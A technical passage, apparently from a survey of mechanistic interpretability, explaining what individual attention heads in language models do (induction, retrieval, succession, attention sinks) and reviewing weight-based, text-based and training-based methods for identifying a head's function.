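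Induction heads, which raise the logit of B after "A B … A", are the clearest example of later heads that use this information. Olsson and colleagues explain how two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. One of their test texts, the opening of a Harry Potter novel, mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. If we treat "Dursley" as one token, the steps are:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to "Mrs" and adds a vector that represents "Mrs" to the stream.
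2. When the text reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, forms a query from that token.
3. The query matches the key at "Dursley", because that key now contains information about "Mrs". The head therefore attends to "Dursley".
4. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

Let W_prev be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its attention on the preceding position, it turns the stream at position j into x(j) + W_prev · x(j−1). The induction head's attention score from position i to position j is then

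x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · x(j) + x(i)ᵀ · W_QK · W_prev · x(j−1)

The second term compares the current token with the token before position j, and in an induction head it is large when they match. The first term depends on the attended token itself and has little influence. The algorithm therefore works whatever A and B are. It needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

GPT-2 seems to have another way of doing this. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies its *position*. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. The trigger and the effect are the same, but a search of the weights for only the four-step mechanism above would miss these heads.

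### How much induction heads contribute

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads could account for most in-context learning, which they define as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measure it as the difference between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stays. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (comparing geometric means). Induction heads form during the same period. One-layer models never form induction heads, and their in-context learning barely develops.

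The two changes could have a common cause, so the researchers also altered the architecture to let each key include part of the key from the preceding position. This removes the need for a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With the alteration, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they did without it.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the researchers consider the same test only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They did no ablations on their full-scale models. They also raise a rival explanation, that models learn to combine heads across layers in general during that window and other mechanisms appear alongside induction heads.

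Induction can also make predictions worse. After the window in training when induction heads form, models were better at predicting the end of "Dursleys". But they were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A copy suppression head could reduce this kind of error.

These results don't show how often heads do induction on ordinary text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B attended as it processed passages from four novels. Of the attention that didn't go to attention sinks, 8.1% went to the previous token. Only 1.7% went to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and another 1.7% went to similar targets that Oskin found by comparing the model's internal states instead of the tokens. But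 a head that rarely attends to a target can still change the prediction a lot when it does, and Oskin ablated no heads in this census to measure that effect.

The same data suggest that the usual description of the trigger is too simple. Positions that followed a one-token match drew about 1.7 times as much attention as other positions at the same distance. The ratio was 3.8 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. Heads that respond to a repeat of "Mrs" therefore respond more strongly to a longer repeat such as "and Mrs". This makes sense as a way to lower the loss, because a longer match is usually better evidence that the text will continue in the same way.

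### Copying meaning instead of tokens

Induction heads can also respond to matches that aren't exact. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the usual test on repeated random tokens but also match more abstract patterns. When the text gives one sentence in English, French and German, one of these heads attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation comes next. Another handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line starts with a month or a colour and whether it then names an animal or a fruit. From the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

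The researchers picked these examples, so we can't tell how much of the heads' behavior they represent. The translation head's attention fits the account better than its output does. On repeated random tokens, it scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying what was there, while a head that copies literally scored 0.89 for copying. The researchers guess that later layers have to process the translation head's output further.

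Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models have separate heads, which they call concept induction heads, for copying whole words. For instance, "windowpane" might be split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". An ordinary induction head would attend to "window" and copy only that. A concept induction head would attend to "ane", because the model has usually assembled a word's meaning by its last token, and would copy the whole word.

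To find such heads, they gave the model a string of random tokens and a name several tokens long, followed by the same random tokens and the first token of the name. In a corrupted version, the first half contained different tokens, so there was nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last random token before the repeated name and patched it into the corrupted run. They then measured whether this raised the probability of the name's *second* token, which the model predicts one position later. A head that copied only the name's first token would have little effect on the second.

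A head could also pass this test by copying several arbitrary tokens at once. But when the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of names, the largest effects were at least three times smaller. Attention patterns were also consistent with the account. In Llama-2-7b, a head's score on the concept test correlated with its attention to the ends of names (r = 0.44), while its score for copying single tokens correlated with its attention to the next token (r = 0.63).

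Ablations showed that the two sets of heads matter for different tasks. Each prompt contained a list of ten words, then a second list that translated, copied or transformed them. Mean-ablating the concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect literal copying in Llama-2-7b. Ablating the token heads stopped that model from copying nonsense but left the other tasks largely intact. Neither ablation stopped the copying of ordinary English words, since either set of heads can copy them.

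With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form that does the same thing. These are single examples, but they are hard to explain if models copy only token by token.

Token heads and concept heads aren't cleanly separated in every model. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, and some heads in Llama-2-7b attend both to the next token and to the end of the word. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may just copy the next "thing". Their evidence for concept induction comes from constructed prompts, so it doesn't show how often these heads copy words in ordinary text.

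### Looking up a passage

Retrieval heads attend to the relevant sentence in a long document while the model copies an answer from it. For example, if a question near the end is about San Francisco, they attend to the earlier sentence about the city. Researchers find these heads with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which they hide a short fact in a long, unrelated text.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) sets out the standard definition. A head retrieves a token if it puts its highest attention weight on that token's position in the hidden fact just as the model generates the same token. The head's score is

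retrieval score = (tokens of the fact that the head retrieves) / (tokens in the fact)

A head that does this for 4 tokens of a 10-token fact scores 0.4. Researchers then average the score over many texts, with the fact at different depths.

The definition describes the effect well but doesn't specify how the head finds the right place. An ordinary induction head would also get a high score, because once the model has written the first word of the hidden fact, the head would attend to the second. A high score doesn't establish that the head caused the model to write the token, so researchers also need ablations.

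*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced these heads and reports that models derived from a base model, for example by chat training or by training on longer texts, use the same heads as the base model. It also argues that methods that save memory by discarding parts of the stored context lose factual accuracy because they disable retrieval heads.

Studies also differ in how strictly they apply the label. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the original threshold of 0.01, which a head can reach by retrieving an average of one token in a hundred. In Llama-3.1-8B, 183 of the 1,024 heads qualified in at least one of five languages. It seems unlikely that retrieval is the main function of all 183.

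Oskin's census gives some idea of what similar heads do in ordinary prose. Oskin identified 16 heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and tested the rule of predicting whatever followed that occurrence. Adding this rule to a simple word-based predictor raised its agreement with Mistral-7B's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Always using the latest occurrence instead added only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

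The heads therefore seem to help pick out the relevant occurrence. In one of the novels, the model completes "to pay the" by copying what followed "the" in an earlier phrase, "to tell the", from the same scene. When the heads were right and a rule based on the longest matching phrase was wrong, the words before the two occurrences usually didn't match at all. Oskin equates these heads with retrieval heads. The evidence is that they are in the same layers that attend to hidden facts in long texts, but the census didn't compare the two groups head by head.

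### Retrieval across languages

Patel and colleagues propose a related function for multilingual models. They hid a fact in a text in one language, had the model answer in another, and looked for heads that attend to the word in the text with the same meaning as the word the model is writing. They call these retrieval-transition heads. Another language model matched the words between languages, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.89 against human judgments, so the scores contain some noise.

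The highest-scoring heads were mostly different from ordinary retrieval heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two top-15 lists shared two heads for English, German and Swahili, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. The new heads were mostly in middle layers, while many of the top retrieval heads were in the last three. To see how much each group matters, the researchers masked 25 heads at a time and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice exam:

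| Heads masked | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 29.3% |
| 25 random heads | 36.1% | 25.5% |
| 25 retrieval heads | 28.8% | 12.1% |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 17.9% | 8.6% |

These averages over five languages hide some exceptions. On Chinese questions, for example, masking retrieval heads hurt Llama more than masking retrieval-transition heads did.

The exam doesn't directly test the proposed function, because each question and its answer were in the same language. Patel and colleagues expected an effect anyway, since earlier research suggests that multilingual models represent concepts in a form close to English and convert them into the output language later. But some scores fell very low. Llama's accuracy in Afrikaans, for example, dropped from 27.4% to 1.0%, well below what guessing would give on questions with up to ten options, which suggests that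 the model often stopped giving a usable answer. The researchers also observed that masking these heads made the model's language less coherent. The heads are clearly important, but they may do something broader than look up words across languages.

### Carrying a task inferred from examples

Given the prompt "big: small, hot: cold, tall:", a model can answer "short" even though the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) traces this ability to a small set of heads whose outputs carry information about the task. The sum of these outputs is a "function vector", which can make the model perform the same task in a different context.

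At the end of such a prompt, these heads attend most strongly to the example answers, here "small" and "cold". This makes the model more likely to perform the same task on the new word. Some of the heads also behave as induction heads on repeated random tokens, but several with a strong effect do not. It is still unclear what triggers these heads in general, because prompts made of labelled examples are unusual text. We don't know how often the same heads pick up an implicit task in an ordinary article or novel, or what else they do there.

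Induction heads and these task-carrying heads are rival explanations of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them in several models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, and concludes that they are distinct mechanisms but that their scores are correlated. If some heads score highly on both measures, removing the induction heads also removes some of the task-carrying heads, so a fair ablation has to remove only heads that belong to one group.

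Part of the dispute is about what in-context learning means. Olsson and colleagues deliberately used a broad definition, which counts any improvement in prediction late in a text. Repeated names and phrases probably contribute a lot to that improvement, and induction heads are well suited to predicting them. Researchers studying function vectors measure whether a model gives the right answer after a few examples. Induction heads could account for most of the improvement late in a text, and task-carrying heads for most of the learning from examples.

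The ablations by Feucht and colleagues support part of this view, since a model without its main token-level induction heads could still translate a list of words by following the pattern. But their concept heads are another candidate for that role, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that these heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning than the token-level ones.

### Turning a token into its successor

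The heads described so far mostly move information without changing it much. Successor heads instead take a token from an ordered series and promote the next one, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", "second" after "first", or "15" after "14". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found them from the weights, using the same calculation that McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7's OV circuit. They checked whether attending to "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day, whereas McDougall and colleagues' test would check whether it lowers the logit of "Monday" itself. They ran this test on numbers, number words, days, months, letters and a few similar series, and called a head a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. Their main example is L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, which scored eight times as high as the next-best head in the model.

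Without such a head, the model's representation after the first MLP layer isn't enough to produce the successor. When the researchers decoded that representation directly into predictions with a trained version of the logit lens, they got the successor less than 1% of the time. The predictions tended to complete common phrases instead, such as "time" after "first".

They also studied how one head can handle so many series. If "February" and "2" share an internal feature for "second in a series", the head could apply one rule to both. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found ten such features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2, for example, is active for "2", "32" and "February". A simple classifier trained only on numerals also identified the correct digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as number words and months.

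As a further test, they edited the features. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head promoted "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, edits like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. The edits worked much less well when the new digit was lower, because the head is biased towards larger numbers in general, and they failed for days and letters. The ten features therefore don't fully explain how the head counts.

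The weights-based test also leaves out half of the algorithm. It shows what the head writes *if* it attends to "14", but not what makes it attend to "14" rather than the other words in a phrase like "low-dose administration of 14- and". That mechanism would be in the QK circuit, which the test doesn't examine.

### What the successor head does on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues went further than most studies in measuring what L12H0 does in general. They took 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. At each position, they mean-ablated the head's direct effect and recorded whether the loss went up. They then sorted the cases where it did, counting a case as succession if one of the five tokens the head attended to most was from an ordered series and the correct next token was its successor.

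Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss in those cases. Another 28.7% fit none of the researchers' categories. The rest came from predicting acronyms, copying, and predicting a member of a series beyond the immediate successor. For example, L12H0 helps the model predict the acronym "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". Gould and colleagues call the head polysemantic, meaning that it performs unrelated functions in different contexts.

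The 38.2% isn't comparable with the 76.9% for L10H7, for several reasons:

- Gould and colleagues sorted the *prompts* and left the head intact. A case counts as succession whatever the head wrote there, as long as the attention and the next token fit. CSPA restricted the head itself and measured how much of its effect remained.
- The 38.2% covers only positions where the head lowered the loss. The 76.9% covers changes in the prediction whether or not they helped.
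- The share changes with the ablation. It was 33% when the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and 27% or 30% when they measured the total effect.

The researchers collected 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, and in all of them L12H0 contributed more than any other head to the logit of the correct next number or letter. Succession is only part of what L12H0 does, but the head seems to be the model's main source of succession, at least in numbered lists.

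### Related words, but not the word itself

Head L1H5 in GPT-2 Small attends from a word to other words in the same category. In a jumbled list, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "red" attends to "blue" and "green". But "cat" doesn't attend to itself or to another "cat" in the list. If the list has no related word, the head attends to the start-of-text marker.

The second part of this behaviour is odd because a head that matches similar vectors should give its highest score to an identical word. L3H0, the duplicate token head, works roughly like that.

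Mean ablation of everything before L1H5 showed that its behaviour depends almost entirely on the token embedding and the first MLP layer. Word order and the first attention layer hardly matter. This makes it possible to calculate the head's attention score for any pair of tokens from the weights. If E is the sum of a token's embedding and the first MLP layer's output for it, the scores are

E · W_QK · Eᵀ

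Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part always contributes zero to a token's score with itself, and in L1H5 the symmetric part alone reproduces the pattern. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions p_k, its eigenvectors, each with a number λ_k, its eigenvalue. The score between tokens x and y is then

score(x, y) = Σ λ_k · (p_k · x) · (p_k · y)

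For a token's score with itself, each term becomes λ_k · (p_k · x)². The square can't be negative, so a term lowers the score only if its eigenvalue λ_k is negative.

Two directions are enough to produce the behaviour. In this invented example, the first direction has eigenvalue 1 and represents the category "animal", while the second has eigenvalue −1 and helps to tell words apart:

| Token | First direction | Second direction | Score with "dog" |
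|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | −1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Monday | 0 | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

"Dog" matches "cat" best, itself second and "Monday" least, which is the order L1H5 needs.

Of the 64 eigenvalues calculated for L1H5, 33 are negative, which is weak evidence by itself because about half the eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix are negative too. Changing the eigenvalues is a better test. Setting the negative ones to zero or making them positive increased each token's attention score with itself while keeping the categories together. Making them more negative strengthened the suppression.

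This is a fairly complete account of how L1H5 attends, at least on word lists, but it doesn't cover what the head writes. Its output might carry information to later layers that a text is listing colours, or help the model continue a series of related words. The tests used shuffled lists from hand-picked categories and didn't measure the effect on the loss, so they don't yet show that L1H5 has a general-purpose function in the full sense.

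### Doing almost nothing

Like L1H5, which falls back to the start-of-text marker, many heads send most of their attention to an attention sink when nothing in the text triggers them. The softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing.

Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 positions and none of them matches its query. If every score is 0, each position gets a weight of 0.001 and the head writes the average of the value vectors at all 1,000 positions. If one position has a score of 10 instead, it gets about 96% of the attention, and the head writes very little if the value vector there is close to zero.

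The sink also works as a threshold. A real match with a score of 5 gets only 0.6% of the attention, so the head does almost nothing. A match with a score of 12 gets about 88%. The head therefore performs this "function" when there is no strong enough match for whatever else it does.

Early studies of BERT suggested the same explanation. Its heads often attended to punctuation and special marker tokens, and later measurements showed that those tokens tend to have small value vectors, so heavy attention to them has little effect.

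In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that about 60% of all attention went to sinks, and in layer 2 the share was 84%. Heads differed a lot in how often they abstained, which Oskin defined as putting at least 90% of their attention on sinks. The median head abstained 3.8% of the time, and a quarter of heads abstained more than 22.6% of the time.

Two of Oskin's other experiments suggest that models depend on having somewhere to put this attention. In the first, he took the attention a head would have given to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 positions. In the layers he tested, this did more damage than setting the head's whole output to zero, so unwanted information from ordinary tokens is worse than none.

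In the second experiment, the models processed up to a million tokens but could attend only to the sink and a window of recent text. When the sink kept its true distance, which was far longer than any in training, the loss rose by more than 0.5 in Mistral-7B and more than 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Oskin moved the sink back within the training range, the loss stayed flat.

This explains why a sink is useful, but not why it forms at a particular position during training. In layer 2 of Mistral-7B, the residual stream at the start-of-text marker is 614 times as long as at a typical token. At the first line break it is 712 times as long, but its length is ordinary at later ones. These differences in length help identify which tokens act as sinks, but they don't explain how those tokens became sinks.

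Attention to a sink also isn't always a sign of inactivity, since a head could write something useful from the same position every time.

### Proposed functions and the state of the evidence

Other functions, such as gathering the topic of a text, are plausible but have less support. A head could attend broadly to content words such as "flour", "oven" and "dough", and raise the logits of other baking words. Researchers have found heads that contribute only in certain kinds of text, such as computer code, other languages or particular subjects, and that promote related words. But "the text is about baking" is too vague to test as a trigger at every position, and nobody has shown that gathering the topic accounts for most of what a particular head does.

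Oskin's census is consistent with topic gathering but doesn't confirm it. In 490 of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads, the largest share of non-sink attention went to content words at least 65 tokens back. Those heads could be gathering the topic, looking up a specific passage or doing something else. The median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common kind of target, so a single label would describe many heads poorly.

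Other proposals rest mainly on attention patterns. Some heads attend to earlier pieces of the same word, perhaps to assemble its meaning. Others attend to a word with a particular grammatical role, such as the object of a verb. In both cases, researchers know more about where the head attends than about what it contributes to the next prediction. They have also searched model weights for heads that map an item to a related one, such as a country to its capital.

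Among the algorithms in this section, none has a measured share of a head's behaviour in the strict sense that copy suppression does in L10H7. L12H0 comes closest. The table shows the kinds of evidence for each:

| Algorithm | Shown on a task or constructed prompts | Shown from the weights | Measured share of behaviour over general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression (L10H7) | Yes | Yes, with gaps in the account of attention | Yes: 76.9% of its direct effect on predictions |
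| Previous-token | Yes | Yes, as part of induction in small models | No; only its share of attention in Mistral-7B |
| Induction | Yes | Yes, in small models without MLPs | No; only its share of attention in Mistral-7B |
| Concept induction | Yes | No | No |
| Retrieval | Yes | No | No; similar heads help predict words in novels |
| Retrieval-transition | Yes | No | No |
| Task-carrying | Yes | No | No |
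| Succession (L12H0) | Yes | Yes for what it writes, no for when it attends | Partly: 38.2% of its loss reduction is on succession prompts |
| Attending to related words (L1H5) | Yes | Yes for attention, no for what it writes | No |
| Attention sink | Yes | No | No; sinks take about 60% of attention in Mistral-7B |

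## How can a head's function be found without choosing a task first?

Researchers found most of the known kinds of head by choosing a behaviour and looking for the heads that produce it. That doesn't help with a head picked at random from GPT-2 Small, because nobody knows which behaviour to test. A researcher can instead start from the head's weights, its effect on ordinary text, its development during training, or the training objective itself. Each approach still needs something in advance:

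| Starting point | What the researcher has to supply | What the method gives |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A list of relations between tokens, or a reader for the head's strongest entries | What the head would write if it attended to a given token |
| Ordinary text | A hypothesis, formed by reading examples | The share of the head's effect that the hypothesis covers |
| Training history | Saved checkpoints, and categories to sort the heads into | Groups of heads that develop in similar ways |
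| Training objective | A model of the data whose best predictor is known | The kinds of head that training ought to produce |

### Reading a head's weights as a table of tokens

A head's OV circuit turns one vector into another, so a researcher can feed it every token in the vocabulary and see which tokens it promotes. McDougall and colleagues did this for L10H7, and Gould and colleagues did it to find successor heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the idea into a general method called MAPS, based on the table

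M = E · W_OV · U

Here E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. If we ignore the final normalisation, the entry in row s and column t is the score the head adds to token t when it attends fully to token s. In a model with GPT-2's vocabulary, each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read. Elhelo and Geva search each table in two directions.

One direction starts with a relation, such as country to capital, and looks for heads that implement it. The researchers collect pairs of tokens that stand in the relation and calculate

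relation score = share of pairs (s, t) in which t is among the k highest entries in row s

If a head's table has the capital among the top ten entries for 20 countries out of 50, the head scores 40%. Elhelo and Geva used the top ten entries (k = 10) for most relations and models, and counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold chosen partly by comparing with randomly initialised heads. They tested 20 relations in six models. Reversing the signs in the table finds heads that *suppress* the related token, and between 20% and 36% of the heads they classified had at least one such suppression relation. Suppression seems fairly common in the weights, although a head may rarely attend to the tokens that would produce it.

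Researchers checked the scores against a running model by giving it prompts such as "This is a document about England" and applying the logit lens to each head's output at the last token. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with the scores from the prompts at 0.85 across heads for capitals and 0.95 for copying names. For the last letter of a word, the correlation was only 0.36, but it rose to 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word.

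They also set the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero and tested whether the model could still use it. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy with all heads | Without the relation's heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
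| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |

The capitals result is impressive because the damage was so specific. But Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at once, so the test supports the ranking as a whole more than the label on any one head. The comparatives result is less specific, since the same ablation lowered the model's performance on other tasks by 29 points.

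MAPS recovered the name movers and negative name movers that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small, along with 25 more heads that perform similar operations. A task circuit would not include those heads if they operate in other contexts. Some of them may instead have suitable weights that they never use.

The other direction starts with a head. Simply taking the largest entries in the table works badly, because tokens with long vectors dominate and all the top entries may come from a few rows. Elhelo and Geva instead find the tokens that the head amplifies most, using the ratio

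‖e_s · W_OV‖ / ‖e_s‖

where e_s is the embedding of token s. They take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, list the five tokens that each one promotes most, and ask GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to describe any pattern or report that there is none. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, which have 2,224 heads between them, GPT-4o found a pattern for 62%. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. One head extended periods of time, from "day" to "month" and from "month" to "year". Others capitalised words or completed fragments, such as "inhib" to "inhibition".

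In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. The 62% is still a generous measure of coverage, because thirty tokens are about 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary and the tokens that a head amplifies most may not be the ones it attends to.

### What the table leaves out

By a late layer, the residual stream at a token's position contains information about the surrounding text. A late head therefore receives different inputs for "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings", but the table has one row for both. Elhelo and Geva tested part of this problem with names that span several tokens, whose meaning the model has to assemble from context. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the weights predicted the heads' output about as well as for single tokens, or better. Context seems to make little difference to the predictions for simple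 facts about a named thing, but short prompts about one subject are an easy test.

The table also uses only the OV circuit. An induction head and a retrieval head could both appear in it as copying heads, because they differ in where they attend. A previous-token head might not appear at all, since it writes information for later heads and doesn't have to promote any particular word. Elhelo and Geva suggest a similar reason for the poor coverage of early layers, where the model may not yet represent things in terms of output tokens.

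One way around this is to compare heads with each other instead of with the vocabulary. A head in GPT-2 Small reads and writes through narrow channels, each a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. If an early head writes into the subspace from which a later head forms its queries, the early head can influence where the later one attends. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured this overlap as

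PK = Σ cos² θ_i

where the θ_i are the 64 principal angles between the two subspaces. The angles are found by pairing the closest directions first, then the closest among those perpendicular to them, and so on. PK is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. If they share ten axes and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 5.3 on average (64² / 768).

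An older measure from Elhage and colleagues, the composition score, multiplies the two heads' matrices and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the originals. A few directions with large weights can dominate the composition score, whereas PK ignores the size of the weights. In a two-layer model without MLPs, PK picked out the links from two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score picked out one of those links and gave relatively high values to many unrelated pairs of heads.

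In GPT-2 Small, one of the strongest links between one head's output and another's query runs from L10H7 to L11H10, the two negative name movers. This link, found by a method that uses no text, fits the evidence from ablation that L11H10 adjusts to what L10H7 has already suppressed.

PK doesn't show what information a link carries, however, or whether the model uses it. Yamagiwa and colleagues could make little sense of the strongest links into later heads' values, only one of which joined two heads with known roles. The choice of measure matters most for the top-ranked pairs, which a researcher would look at first. Rankings by PK and by composition score had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 across all pairs, but −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues judge PK better partly because its top pairs include more heads from the indirect object identification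 circuit, so their evaluation still relies on a task.

### Searching ordinary text

Starting from text takes more computation but measures the thing that training actually changes. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text with and without the head, and record the change in loss at every token.
2. Read the passages where the loss rises most, together with a random sample of the others.
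3. Write down a hypothesis about what triggers the head and how it changes the prediction.
4. Restrict the head to the hypothesised behaviour and measure, on new text, how much of its effect remains.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied the first two steps to a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Two of its heads, L1H6 and L1H7, did induction, but the tokens whose predictions worsened most without L1H6 involved punctuation and special characters more often than those for L1H7. For two other heads, the worst-affected tokens included closing brackets, so the search found a behaviour that a standard test for induction would have missed. Few studies take the fourth step, as McDougall and colleagues did with the ablation that preserves only copy suppression.

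The top of the ranking can fail to show what a head does elsewhere. Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token in a hundred and by 0.005 on all the others. Each group contributes about 0.005 to the average reduction, but a researcher who reads only the top of the list will miss the second. This is partly true of L10H7, since half its benefit is spread over the 95% of completions where it helps least. Reading a random sample doesn't fully solve the problem, because an effect of 0.005 on one token could have almost any explanation. To explain effects that small, a researcher needs a hypothesis precise enough to test on thousands of tokens at once.

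Ranking by increases in loss also misses the places where a head makes the model's predictions worse, as L10H7 often does, so a researcher should rank by KL divergence as well.

Indirect effects can also make a head's function hard to identify. If we ablate a previous-token head, the induction heads that depend on it stop working, so the loss rises most on repeated phrases and the previous-token head would look like an induction head. We could ablate only its direct path to the logits, but then it might appear to do nothing. Self-repair can also shrink the measured effect.

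Removing heads one at a time can also understate their importance because several may do the same job. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a model with 51 million parameters on simple stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to recall later. Ablating four heads separately lowered its accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points. Ablating them together lowered it by 69 points, from 84%, almost twice the sum. The effect on ordinary text was even further from additive. Removing these four of the first layer's sixteen heads raised the loss by about 0.1, as did removing a control set of four. At that rate, removing all sixteen would raise the loss by about 0.4, but it rose by 2.3.

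*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ablates random groups of heads and uses regression to estimate how much each head contributes, because testing every combination is impossible. This needs up to 50 times fewer runs than searching head by head. The paper applies the method to benchmarks for tasks such as maths and coding, but the same regression could use the loss on general text, which doesn't require choosing a task. It would be less reliable there because it assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

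### Following heads through training

Heads that do different things may also develop differently, in which case saved checkpoints could separate them before anyone knows what they do. Xu looks at how varied a head's output is. For each checkpoint, Xu records the head's output at one position in each of about two thousand prompts, finds the perpendicular directions that best describe those outputs, and calculates the share p_i of their total squared length along each direction. The participation ratio is then

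PR = exp(−Σ p_i · log p_i)

The ratio is 1 if the head writes in the same direction on every prompt and 20 if its output is spread evenly over 20 directions. In the model with the code words, the ratio for four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to about 22 as the model learned to recall the word. Before this, they seem to have attended to some default position, and afterwards each attended to wherever the word was.

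A high ratio shows that a head responds to the content of the text, but not what the head does with that content. Xu therefore adds a selectivity screen, which compares the head's attention to a target position with the share that position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. The screen uses six standard targets, including the previous token, the first token, the current token and the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. A head belongs to a target's class if its attention to that target is at least 30 times the even share. The last step is to ablate the selected heads and compare the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

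In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model, Xu ranked heads by how high their ratio stayed over training. Of the top 30, the screen classed 14 as current-token heads, nine as previous-token heads and five as induction heads. Ablating the top six lowered accuracy on an induction test from 16.1% to 0.85%, while ablating random heads lowered it to 10.6%. Only three of the six were induction heads, and ablating any one of the other three alone changed accuracy by a percentage point or less.

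Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model. But the method capped this figure at 20.8%, because it counted only how many of the top 30 heads out of 144, or the top 80 out of 384, fit a class. A separate count, which used random target positions to set the threshold, gave 18.1% and 18.5% in two Pythia models, but between 4.7% and 27.3% in three larger models. Xu accepts that the fraction is not universal. The classes also describe only where heads attend, and knowing that a head "attends to the current token" does not explain what it contributes.

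The method also depends partly on a task, because Xu measures the ratio at the position where the model has to recall or repeat something. It can miss heads that matter, too. Xu trained the small model six times from different random starting points and got a different set of high-ratio heads each time. In the second run, these were all in the last two layers, and ablating them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Ablating the four first-layer heads that had high ratios in the first run lowered the second run's accuracy to 25%, although their ratios in the second run didn't stand out. Xu reports no test of other first-layer heads in that run, so we can't tell whether removing any four of them would have lowered accuracy as much.

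### How the loss responds to a head's weights

Another approach is to measure how precisely training has had to set a head's weights. If we can change them a good deal without raising the loss, the head probably stores little information. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measure this with the refined local learning coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. Hold the rest of the model fixed, and let vol(t) be the volume of settings of the head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than t. The coefficient is

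λ = −log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)], as t approaches zero

λ measures how fast the acceptable region shrinks as we lower t, the allowed increase in loss. Suppose a head has a single weight w, whose best value is 0. If the loss rises as w², the acceptable range is proportional to √t, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, it is flatter near 0, and λ is 1/4.

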